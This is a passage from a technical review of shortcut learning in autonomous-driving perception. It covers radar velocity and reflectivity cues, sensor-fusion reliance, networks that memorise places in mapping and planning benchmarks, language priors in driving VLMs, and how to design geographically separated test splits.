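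These velocities are relative to the radar. *RaMOD* (2026) points out that buildings, guard rails and parked vehicles therefore have a radial velocity whenever the radar moves. From a car driving at 10 metres per second, a parked van 30 degrees to one side appears to approach at 8.7 metres per second. Software usually subtracts the part caused by the radar's own motion, which leaves the van with a compensated velocity of zero, the same as that of a pedestrian walking at right angles to the line of sight.

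The RCS is

σ = 4π r² S_r / S_t,

where S_t is the power density that reaches the object and S_r the power density of its echo back at the radar, a distance r away. An echo is 16 times weaker at twice the distance, so the software corrects for range before it reports the RCS.

A network receives these quantities either as a list of reflections or as a spectrum. Each reflection on a list typically has a position, a velocity and an RCS. A spectrum is a grid that records the echo power for every combination of range, velocity and angle. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) uses spectra with about 65 million values per frame. *RadarPillars* (Musiat, Reichardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that an average radar scan in the View-of-Delft dataset contains 216 points. A spectrum keeps weak echoes that a list omits, but it also keeps more of the sensor's own signature.

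### Micro-Doppler

When a pedestrian walks towards a radar, the torso moves at walking speed, the foot on the ground is still, and the swinging foot moves faster than the torso. This spread of velocities is called micro-Doppler. *Millimetre-wave Radar for Low-Cost 3D Imaging* (2023) explains that micro-Doppler makes body parts distinguishable in a spectrum of range and velocity. A car's body moves as one piece, so it lacks this pattern.

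The cue weakens when a pedestrian crosses the road, because the limbs then swing mostly across the line of sight. Processing can also remove it, since a cell with equally strong echoes at 0 and 3 metres per second has the same mean velocity as a cell with one echo at 1.5. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics* therefore compares an input that keeps only the mean and peak velocity in each cell with a larger one that keeps all 64 velocity bins.

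### Two early classifiers

Ulrich, Gläser and Timm (2020), in *DEEPREFLECS*, trained a very small network, with 1,284 parameters, to classify objects from their radar reflections. Tracking software had already assigned the reflections to objects. The network received five values for each reflection: two coordinates relative to the object, the range, the radar cross-section and the compensated radial velocity. It classified 93.4% of samples correctly. It did best on cars (95.8%) and on small objects that a car can drive over (97.6%), such as drink cans, and worse on pedestrians (83.9%) and cyclists (71.4%).

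The data came from a test track, where a car drove towards each object and braked just before reaching it. The cars and small objects were stationary, while the pedestrian and bicycle dummies moved sideways. Ulrich and colleagues consider this a hard dataset because radial velocity is not enough to separate the classes. However, a dummy crossing at 1.5 metres per second, 10 degrees to one side, still has a radial velocity of 0.26 metres per second, while a parked car has none. Any clear motion in this dataset therefore indicated a pedestrian or cyclist.

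Distance also varied with class. The dataset has about 200 samples per recorded approach for cars, 88 for pedestrians and 48 for cyclists. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the lower counts for pedestrians and cyclists to missing measurements at longer distances, so a network could have learned that a distant object is probably a car. Their ablation does not test this, because it removes a layer of the network rather than an input.

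*DeepHybrid* (Cozma, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) combined both kinds of input by giving the network a small patch of spectrum around each object and the radar cross-section (RCS) of the object's reflections. The test track again had parked cars, stationary metal objects and dummies that crossed sideways.

Mean accuracy over the four classes was 84.2% with the spectrum alone. Adding the RCS raised it to 89.9%, with the largest reported gain for two-wheelers, from 65% to 77%. The RCS alone gave 61.4%, but this varied considerably between training runs. Because Cozma and colleagues centred each patch on its strongest echo, the network could not directly get an object's absolute range or velocity from the patch. Any motion shortcut would have had to use the pattern of velocities inside it.

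### Altering the inputs of a trained network

In *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar*, Tatarchenko and Rambach (2023) tested a slightly modified DeepReflecs on classifying objects from both a test track and real roads. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average over the classes, was 0.866. This fell to 0.431 when they set 5% of the values to zero for one input, the sideways position of each reflection on the object.

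The collapse of DeepReflecs probably came from the unfamiliar zeros rather than from extreme reliance on sideways position. The evidence comes from a second network, which counts how many reflections fall into each of 20 bins for each input, so the experimenters can leave a value out without replacing it. Its accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.899 with 5% of the sideways positions missing, and to 0.881 with 90% missing, so sideways position was evidently a minor cue for this network.

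The design of DeepReflecs may explain why so few zeros harmed performance so much. DeepReflecs summarises an object by taking the largest value of each internal feature over all reflections, so one odd reflection can alter the summary. For an object with 20 reflections, the chance that at least one has an altered value is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Removing 90% of the heights did more harm to the histogram network, which then confused bridges and street lights with cars, pedestrians and small objects on the road. In another case, the network mistook a manhole cover for something a car could drive under, but classified it correctly after Tatarchenko and Rambach removed the cover's largest height value. The histograms also don't preserve which velocity belongs to which position, yet this network outperformed DeepReflecs, so detailed links between velocity and position may not matter much for this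 task.

*Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar* (2026) removes velocity information without emptying the input by spreading the average power evenly over all velocities. This raised the tracker's position error from 9 to 71 centimetres. The same operation raised it to 41 centimetres when applied to angle and 47 when applied to range. The tests used hidden objects rather than traffic, but the method would also work on road data.

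### Training without velocity or reflectivity

Most radar ablations instead train a new network without the input being tested. Musiat and colleagues did this with PointPillars on View-of-Delft. All versions in the table received each point's position and RCS, and the figures are AP in per cent.

| Velocity inputs | Mean | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and compensated | 39.5 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 62.8 |
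| Compensated only | 38.6 | 33.7 | 24.7 | 57.6 |
| Relative only | 32.3 | 33.7 | 20.1 | 43.2 |

When Musiat and colleagues removed the compensated velocity, AP fell by nearly 20 points for cyclists and by more than 5 for pedestrians. They explain that relative velocities change with the speed of the recording vehicle, which distorts the typical velocity pattern of each kind of road user. AP for cars rose by 3.5 points whether they removed the compensated or the relative velocity, which may just be variation between training runs. They did not train a version without any velocity, so the total value of the cue is unknown.

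Other experiments also show that velocity matters. In *MutualForce* (2025), which combines radar with lidar, radial velocities added 8.06 points of AP for pedestrians and 2.52 for cyclists. *V2X-Radar* (2024) reports a gain of 3.41 points for vehicles in rain, fog and snow, and smaller gains for pedestrians and cyclists. In *Semantic Segmentation of Radar Detections using Convolutions on Point Clouds* (2023), removing velocity greatly reduced F1, a score that combines precision and recall, while removing the RCS made almost no difference.

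The last result seems to conflict with DeepHybrid, where the RCS added 5.7 points, but the tasks differ. The segmentation network had to separate pedestrians and vehicles from a large static background, for which motion is an obvious cue. DeepHybrid received objects that other software had already found, and its dummies moved in the direction in which radar measures motion worst.

In April 2026, Alsharif, Gu and colleagues published a more careful comparison, *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds*. They built point clouds from spectra in RADIal, a driving dataset with high-resolution radar, and varied the detection threshold to keep anywhere from a small fraction to more than half of the spectrum's cells. They trained each version ten times because F1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs.

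Adding velocity to positions alone raised F1 by an average of 3.6 points, and adding the amplitude of the strongest response over all angles raised it by 2.0. Adding both raised it by 4.6 points, less than the 5.6 points the separate gains sum to, so their benefits partly overlap. This amplitude measures echo strength but is not a calibrated radar cross-section (RCS).

A detector using point clouds that kept 30.8% of the spectrum's cells matched one trained on the full spectrum, with an F1 of 91.5%. Including neighbouring cells and a coarse description of the response at other angles lowered the required share to 7.2%. Discarding most of the spectrum therefore doesn't necessarily remove the cues a detector uses, at least on this dataset, whose scenes Alsharif and colleagues describe as limited in diversity.

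### Motion, range and the recording set-up as shortcuts

The ablations show that velocity is useful, but not that it is a shortcut, because a network could use velocity when it is informative and still recognise a person who stands still. None of these radar studies changes an object's motion while keeping everything else the same, so there is very little direct evidence of a shortcut. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022) noted how little research explains the decisions of networks with radar inputs.

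One hypothesis is that radar networks treat motion as a substitute for "road user". This is plausible for the early classifiers, because the pedestrians and cyclists in their data always moved and the cars never did. *RadarOSV* (2026), a system that labels the space around a vehicle from radar, assigned a moving class to 91.3% of 13,306 moving objects. Its difficult cases include pedestrians and queuing cars slower than 2 metres per second. But slow objects are also harder to separate from the ground and buildings, so these misses do not prove that the system relies on a shortcut.

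Editing the velocities would provide a better test. A tester could subtract the mean velocity from all the reflections of a pedestrian walking towards the radar, so that the body appears to stay in place but the velocity spread from the limbs (the micro-Doppler) remains. A second edit would set every reflection to the mean velocity, which keeps the overall motion but removes the micro-Doppler. As a control, a third edit would add a small constant to every velocity, leaving the person at an ordinary walking speed. If only the first edit makes the detector miss the person, the detector depends on overall motion. Giving a parked car's reflections a walking speed would test the reverse error. Recordings of the same dummy walking and standing at the same spot could then confirm the result without editing.

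A vehicle can also ignore a stationary object for reasons unrelated to learning. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that radar systems often filter out stationary detections by design, because an overhead sign or bridge might otherwise trigger the brakes. Retraining the network will not help if this filter removes a standing pedestrian.

The network may also use range as a substitute for class, a hypothesis suggested by the shortage of distant pedestrians and cyclists in the DeepReflecs data. This would be simple to test because range is a separate input from the coordinates on the object. A tester could change a nearby pedestrian's range from 15 to 60 metres and leave the other four inputs alone. A switch to "car" would indicate the shortcut, unless the network was reacting to an implausible combination, such as too many reflections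 for that distance. Thinning the reflections to a realistic number would control for this.

Networks may also rely on reflections specific to the recording site, though this is untested. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) describes how radio waves that bounce along several paths can produce moving detections where nothing is moving. A metal fence beside a test track might add the same false reflections to every pedestrian recording made there. Ulrich and colleagues kept each approach entirely in training or entirely in test data, but this does not rule out the problem if both sets come from the same track. Recording the same objects with the same radar at a second site would show whether the network relies on these reflections.

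The evidence on whether radar networks rely on patterns specific to one sensor is incomplete. The radar in RADIal marks the signals of its transmitting antennas in a way that makes each object appear several times along the velocity axis. Alsharif and colleagues found this pattern in the spectra, so a network trained on them is exposed to it, but it is not known whether the network depends on it. Like Ulrich and colleagues in 2020, they argue that point clouds should transfer between radars better than spectra do, but neither group tested a second sensor. Mounting two different radars side by side on one car would test this, because both would record the same scene.

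In *RadarGen* (2025), a detector trained on real radar data did worse on reflections that a model had generated from camera images. The researchers suggest that the detector had adapted to fine properties of the real data, but errors in the generated reflections would explain the result equally well.

### Dependence on one sensor

Fusion networks combine cameras, lidar and sometimes radar so that one sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will. Suppose a network adds a lidar score and a camera score and converts the sum into a probability p that an object is a pedestrian. With the usual training loss, the correction that reaches each branch for a real pedestrian is proportional to 1 − p. If the lidar branch already brings p to 0.95, the camera branch receives a tenth of the correction it would get at p = 0.5, its starting point without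 lidar. The camera branch therefore learns slowly from pedestrians that are easy to detect with lidar, even if they are clearly visible in the camera image. And if both sensors always work during training, the network is not prepared for losing one.

The common remedy is to switch off a sensor at random during training. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15%. The resulting detector kept 85.2% of its mAP when all cameras failed and 67.3% when the lidar failed. Part of the loss without lidar was unavoidable because a camera does not measure distance, so these results are not enough to conclude that the detector relied too much on lidar.

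Training another network on the remaining sensor alone would separate the two effects:

loss of information = fused score − single-sensor score

unjustified reliance = single-sensor score − fused score with the other sensor missing

Suppose a fused detector has an mAP of 70%, which falls to 47% without lidar. If a camera-only detector of similar design reaches 60%, the missing lidar information accounts for 10 of the 23 lost points. The other 13 reflect the fused detector's failure to use information still available from the cameras. If the camera-only detector also reaches 47%, the drop gives no sign of unjustified reliance on lidar.

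*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 3D panoptic segmentation, which labels points by class and also separates individual objects. It repeatedly finds that fusing data from a corrupted sensor and a sound one gives worse results than using the sound one alone. The sound sensor's data are still available, so lost information cannot fully explain the failure. Sensor failures and calibration drift reduced the quality score of leading methods by 5 to 16 points. A network that estimates each sensor's reliability lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for an existing fusion method.

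The way a test represents a missing sensor can exaggerate reliance. *ModalPatch* (2026) drops camera and lidar inputs independently, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and replaces them with zeros for most of the detectors it compares. DeepReflecs collapsed when given a few zeros, so a large drop in performance in such a test could reflect reliance on the missing sensor or a reaction to the zeros themselves. *SARFusion* (2026) lists training with masked sensors among the existing remedies. This training encourages the network to use each sensor, but it also accustoms the network to empty inputs.

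An average over all objects may also hide where reliance is justified. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the rate for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. Lidar was more dominant behind the vehicle than in front. A detector that relied on lidar equally everywhere could score well overall and still miss cones that its cameras had recorded.

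These failure tests concern cameras and lidar, and there is little comparable evidence for radar in a fused system. However, combined sensors allow an unusually clean test of the motion shortcut. A tester could set the compensated radar velocities of a walking pedestrian to zero and leave the lidar points unchanged. The lidar data would still contain the person's shape and position, so if a lidar-only detector finds the pedestrian and the fused one does not, missing information cannot explain the fused detector's failure.

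## Memorised places and expected scenes

The context tests described so far concern things in view, such as the bicycle under a rider. A network can also output things that none of its sensors detect. Suppose a training drive passed a brick church opposite a side street. The network may learn to output the side street whenever its cameras show the church, even if a bus hides it. Churches do not generally stand opposite side streets, so this association holds only at that place.

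A network can also learn what a type of scene usually contains. If most large junctions in the training data have a pedestrian crossing, the network may predict one at every large junction. This prediction is correct in many streets, but it is a false detection where there is no crossing.

Relying on memorised places or expected scenes can be useful, just as knowing the route helps a commuter. Memory of places becomes a shortcut if the maker intends the vehicle to drive on streets missing from the training data, or if roadworks have moved the lanes since the data was recorded.

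### Maps drawn from memory

The clearest evidence comes from online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from current sensor data. The map typically reaches 30 metres ahead and behind. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

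In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how far the test locations were from the training locations in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities. Both datasets kept each drive within a single set, but the recording cars often returned to the same streets. Lilja and colleagues made new splits that separate the sets by area within each city, and others that hold out whole cities or districts. The table gives results for the mapping network MapTRv2 with camera input.

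| Dataset and split | Test samples within 5 m of a training sample | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 85.5% | 72.7 |
| nuScenes, separate areas | 1.1% | 26.2 |
| nuScenes, separate cities or districts | – | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2, original | 41.9% | 65.3 |
| Argoverse 2, separate areas | 0% | 55.2 |
| Argoverse 2, separate cities | – | 45.5 |

These scores alone do not prove that the network had memorised places, because each split also changes the streets used for training and testing, but other results make memorisation the likely explanation. For example, a network trained on the original nuScenes split drew a branch to a parallel road that was not visible in any of its input images. The network used only current images, so it could not have taken the branch from earlier ones.

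Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the separated one. The extra frames showed the same streets from slightly different positions, which helps a network recognise those streets but teaches it little about others.

The overlap also affected design decisions. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an additional task raised its mAP from 56.6% to 59.8% on the original nuScenes split, but left it unchanged at 48.8% on the separated Argoverse 2 split.

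### Familiar places and familiar layouts

Streets near the training data also tend to have similar layouts, so a low score in a new area may reflect an unfamiliar place, an unfamiliar layout or both. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the two effects. They measured each validation sample's distance to the nearest training sample and the difference between its map and the most similar training map. The two measures had a correlation of 0.72 on the original nuScenes split.

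They then selected samples close to the training data (within five metres) and samples farther away, matching the two groups by how familiar their layouts were. Their score for place memory is

O_loc = (M_far − M_close) / M_close,

where M is the median error of the drawn lines. If the median error is 2 metres at close locations and 2.5 metres at distant ones, O_loc is 0.25. The four mapping networks they tested on nuScenes scored between 0.24 and 0.57. MapTRv2 scored 0.25 there but only 0.07 on Argoverse 2.

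Error was also higher on unfamiliar layouts. For MapTRv2 on the original nuScenes split, error correlated more strongly with how unusual the layout was (0.57) than with distance from the training data (0.38). Unusual junctions are also harder to draw, which may explain part of the first correlation.

Layout still affected scores when the training and test areas were separate. Hubbertz and colleagues built another Argoverse 2 split that made the test layouts as different as possible from the training layouts. MapTRv2 scored 34% on it, compared with 50% and 58% on two geographic splits. A network can therefore still gain points on a geographic split by reproducing typical roads.

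Removing training samples with nearly identical maps slightly improved results on most splits, while removing the same number at random never did. This fits Lilja and colleagues' finding that more frames from the same drives hardly help in new places.

Mapping research has partly adopted splits that separate training and test regions. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the input, reports results with and without this separation. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) uses separate regions, but 11% of its nuScenes samples still overlap, measured within a 30-metre radius. *MapLightning* (2026) keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection, on the grounds that overlap matters less for moving objects than for permanent road features.

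That argument is reasonable for moving cars but weaker for parked ones. A detector could also learn where cars usually appear in a particular street.

### Planners on familiar streets

Memory of places can also affect a vehicle's planned path. NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 100 for safety, staying on the road and progress. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene.

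Each planner had two versions, one trained on the original split and one on a geographically separated split. Both were tested on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither version's training data. The original version's training data might have included another drive through the same place, while the separated version's did not. Using the same test scenes for both versions avoids a weakness of the earlier mapping comparison, which used different ones.

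The table gives the original version's lead over the separated version in points. A place counts as visited if a drive in the original training set passed within five metres in nearly the same direction.

| Planner | Input | Visited places (6,769 scenes) | Other places (1,172 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | +6.9 | +0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | +5.0 | −2.8 |
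| DrivoR | Cameras | +4.0 | +0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | Only the vehicle's own motion | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Ego-MLP serves as a control because it works without sensors and so cannot recognise a place. The other models gained most of their advantage in places where a training drive had passed. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of the scenes after training on the original split and in 10.6% after training on the separated split, often because its path left the road.

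DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also produce maps, and 65% of the mapped area was hidden or outside the camera images. The original DiffusionDrive reached an IoU of 0.65 for hidden road and 0.66 for visible road, while the separated version reached 0.48 and 0.54 respectively. Training both versions without the mapping task left the gap in driving score almost unchanged, so memorising places does not require that task.

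Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two planners and tested them on recorded scenes. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens and co-authors had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data of another planner, DrivoR, and found no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered views. The two studies used different planners as well as different test images, so it is still unclear whether re-rendering reduces the benefit of having memorised a place.

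Removing a city also removes its style of road, so the 11 points cannot all be attributed to memorised places. The comparison between visited places and unvisited ones is better evidence, because Poh and colleagues found the same pattern within individual cities.

### Answers without an image

A vision-language model answering a question about a driving scene can draw on the image, the wording of the question and associations from training. A language prior is the tendency to give an answer that usually fits such a question, whatever the image shows.

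*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test set that measures this by degrading or withholding the image. It contains 20,498 question-answer pairs and 15 artificial corruptions, including darkness, snow and camera failure. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how other road users are moving. Random guessing would score about 33%.

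| Model | Normal image (%) | Black image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People scored 93.3% with normal images. A black image contains no information about the road, so any accuracy above chance must come from the question and the model's training. The questions contain clues, such as the name of the camera and the object's position in the image. Answers such as "going ahead" are also common. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, about 79% of the answers on the vehicle's own future movement were "going straight".

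Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but the way they selected questions may have preserved some of the problem. They favoured questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, to make sure the image contained enough information. A question that GPT-4o answered correctly by guessing would also pass this filter.

A model that uses images could still score the same with and without them, because it might correct some guesses and misread the images on other questions. The sharp drops for Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL show that some models' answers depend on the input image, although scores below chance could also mean that they declined to answer. A stronger test would pair each question with two images that have different correct answers. A model that relies only on its language prior would give the same answer for both.

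Tests with corrupted images gave similar results. Corrupting the images lowered people's average score on questions about the vehicle's own behaviour from 69.5 to 54.1, but lowered GPT-4o's only from 45.4 to 44.3. A model that appears robust may therefore be making little use of the image. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

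### Reasoning in words about accidents

Some developers train driving models to reason in words before choosing an action, hoping the models will attend to causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested counterfactual reasoning, a form of this in which the model considers whether an accident would have happened without its cause.

Two versions of each of five open models were trained on accident videos. Both describe the scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed. One also writes a counterfactual explanation before choosing. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

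| Measurement | Without counterfactual reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the right action is to stop | 21.7 | 45.7 |
| Correct when the right action is to keep speed | 59.3 | 45.1 |
| Stops or slows in accident-free videos | 25.0 | 69.0 |
| Changes its decision when the accident's cause is hidden | 45.7 | 52.4 |
| Changes its decision when an irrelevant object is hidden | 45.7 | 54.6 |
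| Changes its decision when part of the background is hidden | 45.8 | 51.9 |

Counterfactual training made the model more likely to stop, including when there was no accident. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, did not remove this tendency. The reasoning also did not focus the model's attention more closely on the object that caused the accident.

Hiding part of the background serves as a control. It changed 51.9% of the model's decisions, while hiding the actual cause changed 52.4%, so hiding the cause had almost no additional effect. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. The version of the model without counterfactual reasoning was no more selective, so the reasoning failed to correct this weakness but did not create it.

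Oh and Lee also inserted text into the accident-free videos to test whether hazard words triggered the caution. The model with counterfactual reasoning stopped or slowed in 72% of videos with hazard-related text and 79% with neutral text, so hazard words do not explain its caution. A general preference for stopping fits the results better, but these tests do not show how the training produced it.

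Such a preference can even improve a benchmark score, because most drives in the data go straight and a model that rarely turns can have a low average error. In a further test on ordinary driving, counterfactual training reduced the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways from 8.9% to 3.1%. Among drives in which the human driver did move sideways, the share fell from 17.9% to 6.0%.

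### Night, snow, missing markings and other countries

Changing the conditions can expose reliance on familiar scenes, but most real changes remove several cues at once.

| Condition | Familiar cue that is lost or changed | Other changes that could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Colour, surface detail and distant buildings | Image noise, glare and different traffic |
| Snow | Lane markings, kerbs and road texture | Falling flakes, low contrast and winter clothing |
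| Unmarked road | Painted lines | Narrower roads, rural surroundings and less training data |
| Another country | Side of the road, signs and markings | New places, buildings, vehicles and sometimes sensors |

DriveBench changes one condition at a time by adding artificial darkness or snow to the same image, so the street and traffic stay the same. This isolates the overall effect of the darkness or snow, but not the effect of losing a particular cue. Artificial darkness may also lack the headlights and reflections of a real night.

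To test how a network handles unmarked roads, an experimenter could paint over the lane lines in an image and leave the kerbs and traffic unchanged. As a control, they could repaint an equal area of bare asphalt. If the predicted lanes shift when the lines are removed but not in the control, the network depends on the lines. That dependence may be reasonable, because the kerbs alone may not show how many lanes there are.

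Snow makes mapping scores especially hard to interpret. The ground-truth labels in nuScenes come from a stored map, which would still include lane lines hidden by snow. A network that has memorised the street could therefore score higher than one that draws only the visible ones.

Night can have the opposite effect by hiding the buildings that a network uses to recognise a place. Testing in both familiar and new places would help to separate this loss of recognition from a general difficulty with darkness. The following mAP values are invented.

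| | Place in the training data | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 70 | 30 |
| Night | 40 | 27 |

Darkness lowers the score by 30 points in the familiar place but only 3 in the new one. This suggests that most of the drop in the familiar place comes from the model failing to recognise it, although the new place's score of 30 also had less room to fall.

Tests in other countries usually change even more. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for the planner SparseDrive, trained only on Boston data. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village. Queenstown and Holland Village are both in Singapore, so driving on the left cannot explain the difference between them.

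Experiments with simulated driving policies suggest that whether a policy learns to keep to one side of the road everywhere depends on how it is trained. These policies choose how a vehicle moves in a simulator, so the experiments do not test camera perception. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a policy trained in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, kept to the left in Boston and collided head-on with another vehicle. In *TerraZero* (2026), a policy trained only on right-hand traffic scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, almost the same as the 0.748 of a policy whose training included Singapore. The training of the right-hand-only policy rewarded progress along the road and varied how the vehicles moved.

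Mirroring a recording would be a simple test for a perception network. A mirrored Boston recording shows traffic on the left but keeps the same weather, buildings and road users. The lettering on signs would be reversed, so the tester should restore it, or cover it in both versions. The test would show little for the many networks already trained on mirrored images.

Unlabelled recordings from the new country can help. In *Exploring Semi-Supervised Learning for Online Mapping* (2024), adding 100 unlabelled drives from Singapore to labelled training data from Boston raised a network's mIoU from 11.1% to 17.0%. The improvement does not show which unfamiliar cue had caused the low score.

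### What a test split must separate

The main things that recorded drives in the training and test sets can share are place, route, time and recording vehicle.

A five-metre limit between samples helps find likely matches but is too small to separate training from test data in a mapping dataset. Two maps that each reach 30 metres ahead and behind can overlap until their centres are 60 metres apart. When Lilja and colleagues removed the remaining samples within 60 metres of the training data, MapTRv2's mAP fell only from 26.2% to 25.8%, so their boundary was adequate. Splitting the data by neighbourhood tests a model on new streets in a known city, and splitting it by city also tests the model on new styles of road.

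Drives often cross the boundary between two areas. Lilja and colleagues cut such drives in nuScenes, so parts of the same drive end up in different sets and may share the same weather, light and car in front. Keeping whole drives together prevents this, but may require discarding drives that cross the boundary. At one Singapore drop-off zone in nuScenes, some drives turn in and others continue straight, so a planner tested on only one of these routes could score well by following a memorised path.

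Two drives an hour apart can show the same parked cars and roadworks. Recording on different days reduces this overlap, and recording in different seasons also varies the trees and light. A test of memory should use recordings of the same place made after the road has changed. A network that still draws the old lanes is relying on memory.

**Recording vehicle.** A dataset may have the same camera height, lidar and calibration on every street. *GenMapping* (2024) reports that its mapping network, trained on nuScenes, scored an mIoU of 40.4% on that dataset but 10.1% on Argoverse. The places and the recording vehicles both changed, so either or both could have caused the drop. Driving two differently equipped vehicles along the same route at the same time would isolate the vehicle's effect. Even one vehicle within a dataset can distort a result. Latent TransFuser's difference of −2.8 points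 at unvisited places shrank to −0.2 without about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

A final test for a vehicle meant to work in new cities should separate all four. But if the score drops, such a test cannot show which change was responsible, so developers also need smaller comparisons that change one factor at a time. The unit of analysis should be whole drives rather than frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

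The sets should also contain similar mixtures of road types, weather and cities. Poh and colleagues' geographic split raised the share of Las Vegas scenes in the test set from 33.5% to 55.6%. When each version of Ego-MLP, a model with no sensors, was tested on its own split's test set, the geographic-split version scored 2.3 points higher than the original-split version. When both were tested on the same scenes, it scored 1.5 points lower.

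## Choosing which attributes to audit

A test on new streets can show that a network does worse there, but developers have to split the results by attributes such as clothing, pose or the surface underfoot to find out which pedestrians it misses. They can name far more attributes than they can test, and findings about image classifiers are one guide to which to try first.

### From a classifier finding to a road test

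The inference runs as follows:

Premise 1: Image classifiers rely on cue X.

Premise 2: The driving network's training data contain a similar correlation between X and the correct output.

Premise 3: X can change on the roads where the vehicle must operate.

Conclusion: Developers should audit the driving network for an attribute that tracks X.

The case for auditing clothing because of its texture assumes that perception models rely on texture. Image classifiers offer weak support for this, because tests of the same classifier have given conflicting results on whether it relies more on texture or on shape, and classification is a different task from driving perception. Street-scene segmentation networks lose much of their accuracy when diffusion smooths surfaces, which is more relevant evidence than any result on ImageNet photographs.

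Developers can check the second premise before training by counting. Suppose 95% of the labelled pedestrians in a dataset stand on a pavement, as do 20% of the other upright objects that the detector has to reject. Seeing pavement then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, and seeing none multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.80, or one sixteenth. This cue would help a network a lot, mostly by letting it reject objects with no pavement under them. If both ratios were close to 1, the dataset would contain no such shortcut, though the network could still have learned one from its pretraining images. The ratios for most clothing patterns may well be close to 1, because people wear many different fabrics. A failure on an unusual fabric would then more likely come from a lack of examples than from a shortcut.

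The third premise holds for clothing almost anywhere, but it fails for some other cues. For example, the sky is always above the road, so testing a model on upside-down streets would waste effort.

The conclusion also assumes that the attribute varies with X and little else. A reflective jacket changes a person's texture, but also their brightness, their contrast with the background and, at night, their visible outline. A higher miss rate for people in such jackets would not by itself be evidence that the model relies on texture.

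A classifier finding therefore justifies testing a detector for the same dependence, but does not show that the detector has it. If the finding raises from 10% to 30% a developer's estimate of the probability that the detector depends on clothing texture, that is enough to justify an evening on a test track with a dummy and several coats. It is not enough to justify rebuilding the training set, because by that estimate there is still a 70% chance that the fault does not exist.

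A perception model may rely on an attribute even if no study has found that image classifiers do. The research on ImageNet, for example, gave no reason to suspect that a lidar detector might depend on the intensity of returns from licence plates or on the height of its coordinate origin.

### Building and ranking the list

Some candidate attributes come from known shortcuts and others from accidents. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) quotes an account in which the system classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Pushing a bicycle, crossing away from a junction and darkness are therefore all attributes to audit. Sensor physics suggests more attributes, including some that may not have caused an accident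 yet. For example, retroreflective material sends headlight beams straight back and can overexpose part of a camera image, and a person walking at right angles to a radar beam has almost no Doppler velocity.

Two standards call for this kind of search. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. It calls for manufacturers to identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, test known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data. Both leave the choice of attributes largely to the manufacturer's analysis.

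The next step is to turn each cue into something that people can label and a tester can change.

| Cue | Attributes | What tends to change with them | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Clothing pattern or material | Brightness, contrast with the background | The same figure in two fabrics of equal average brightness |
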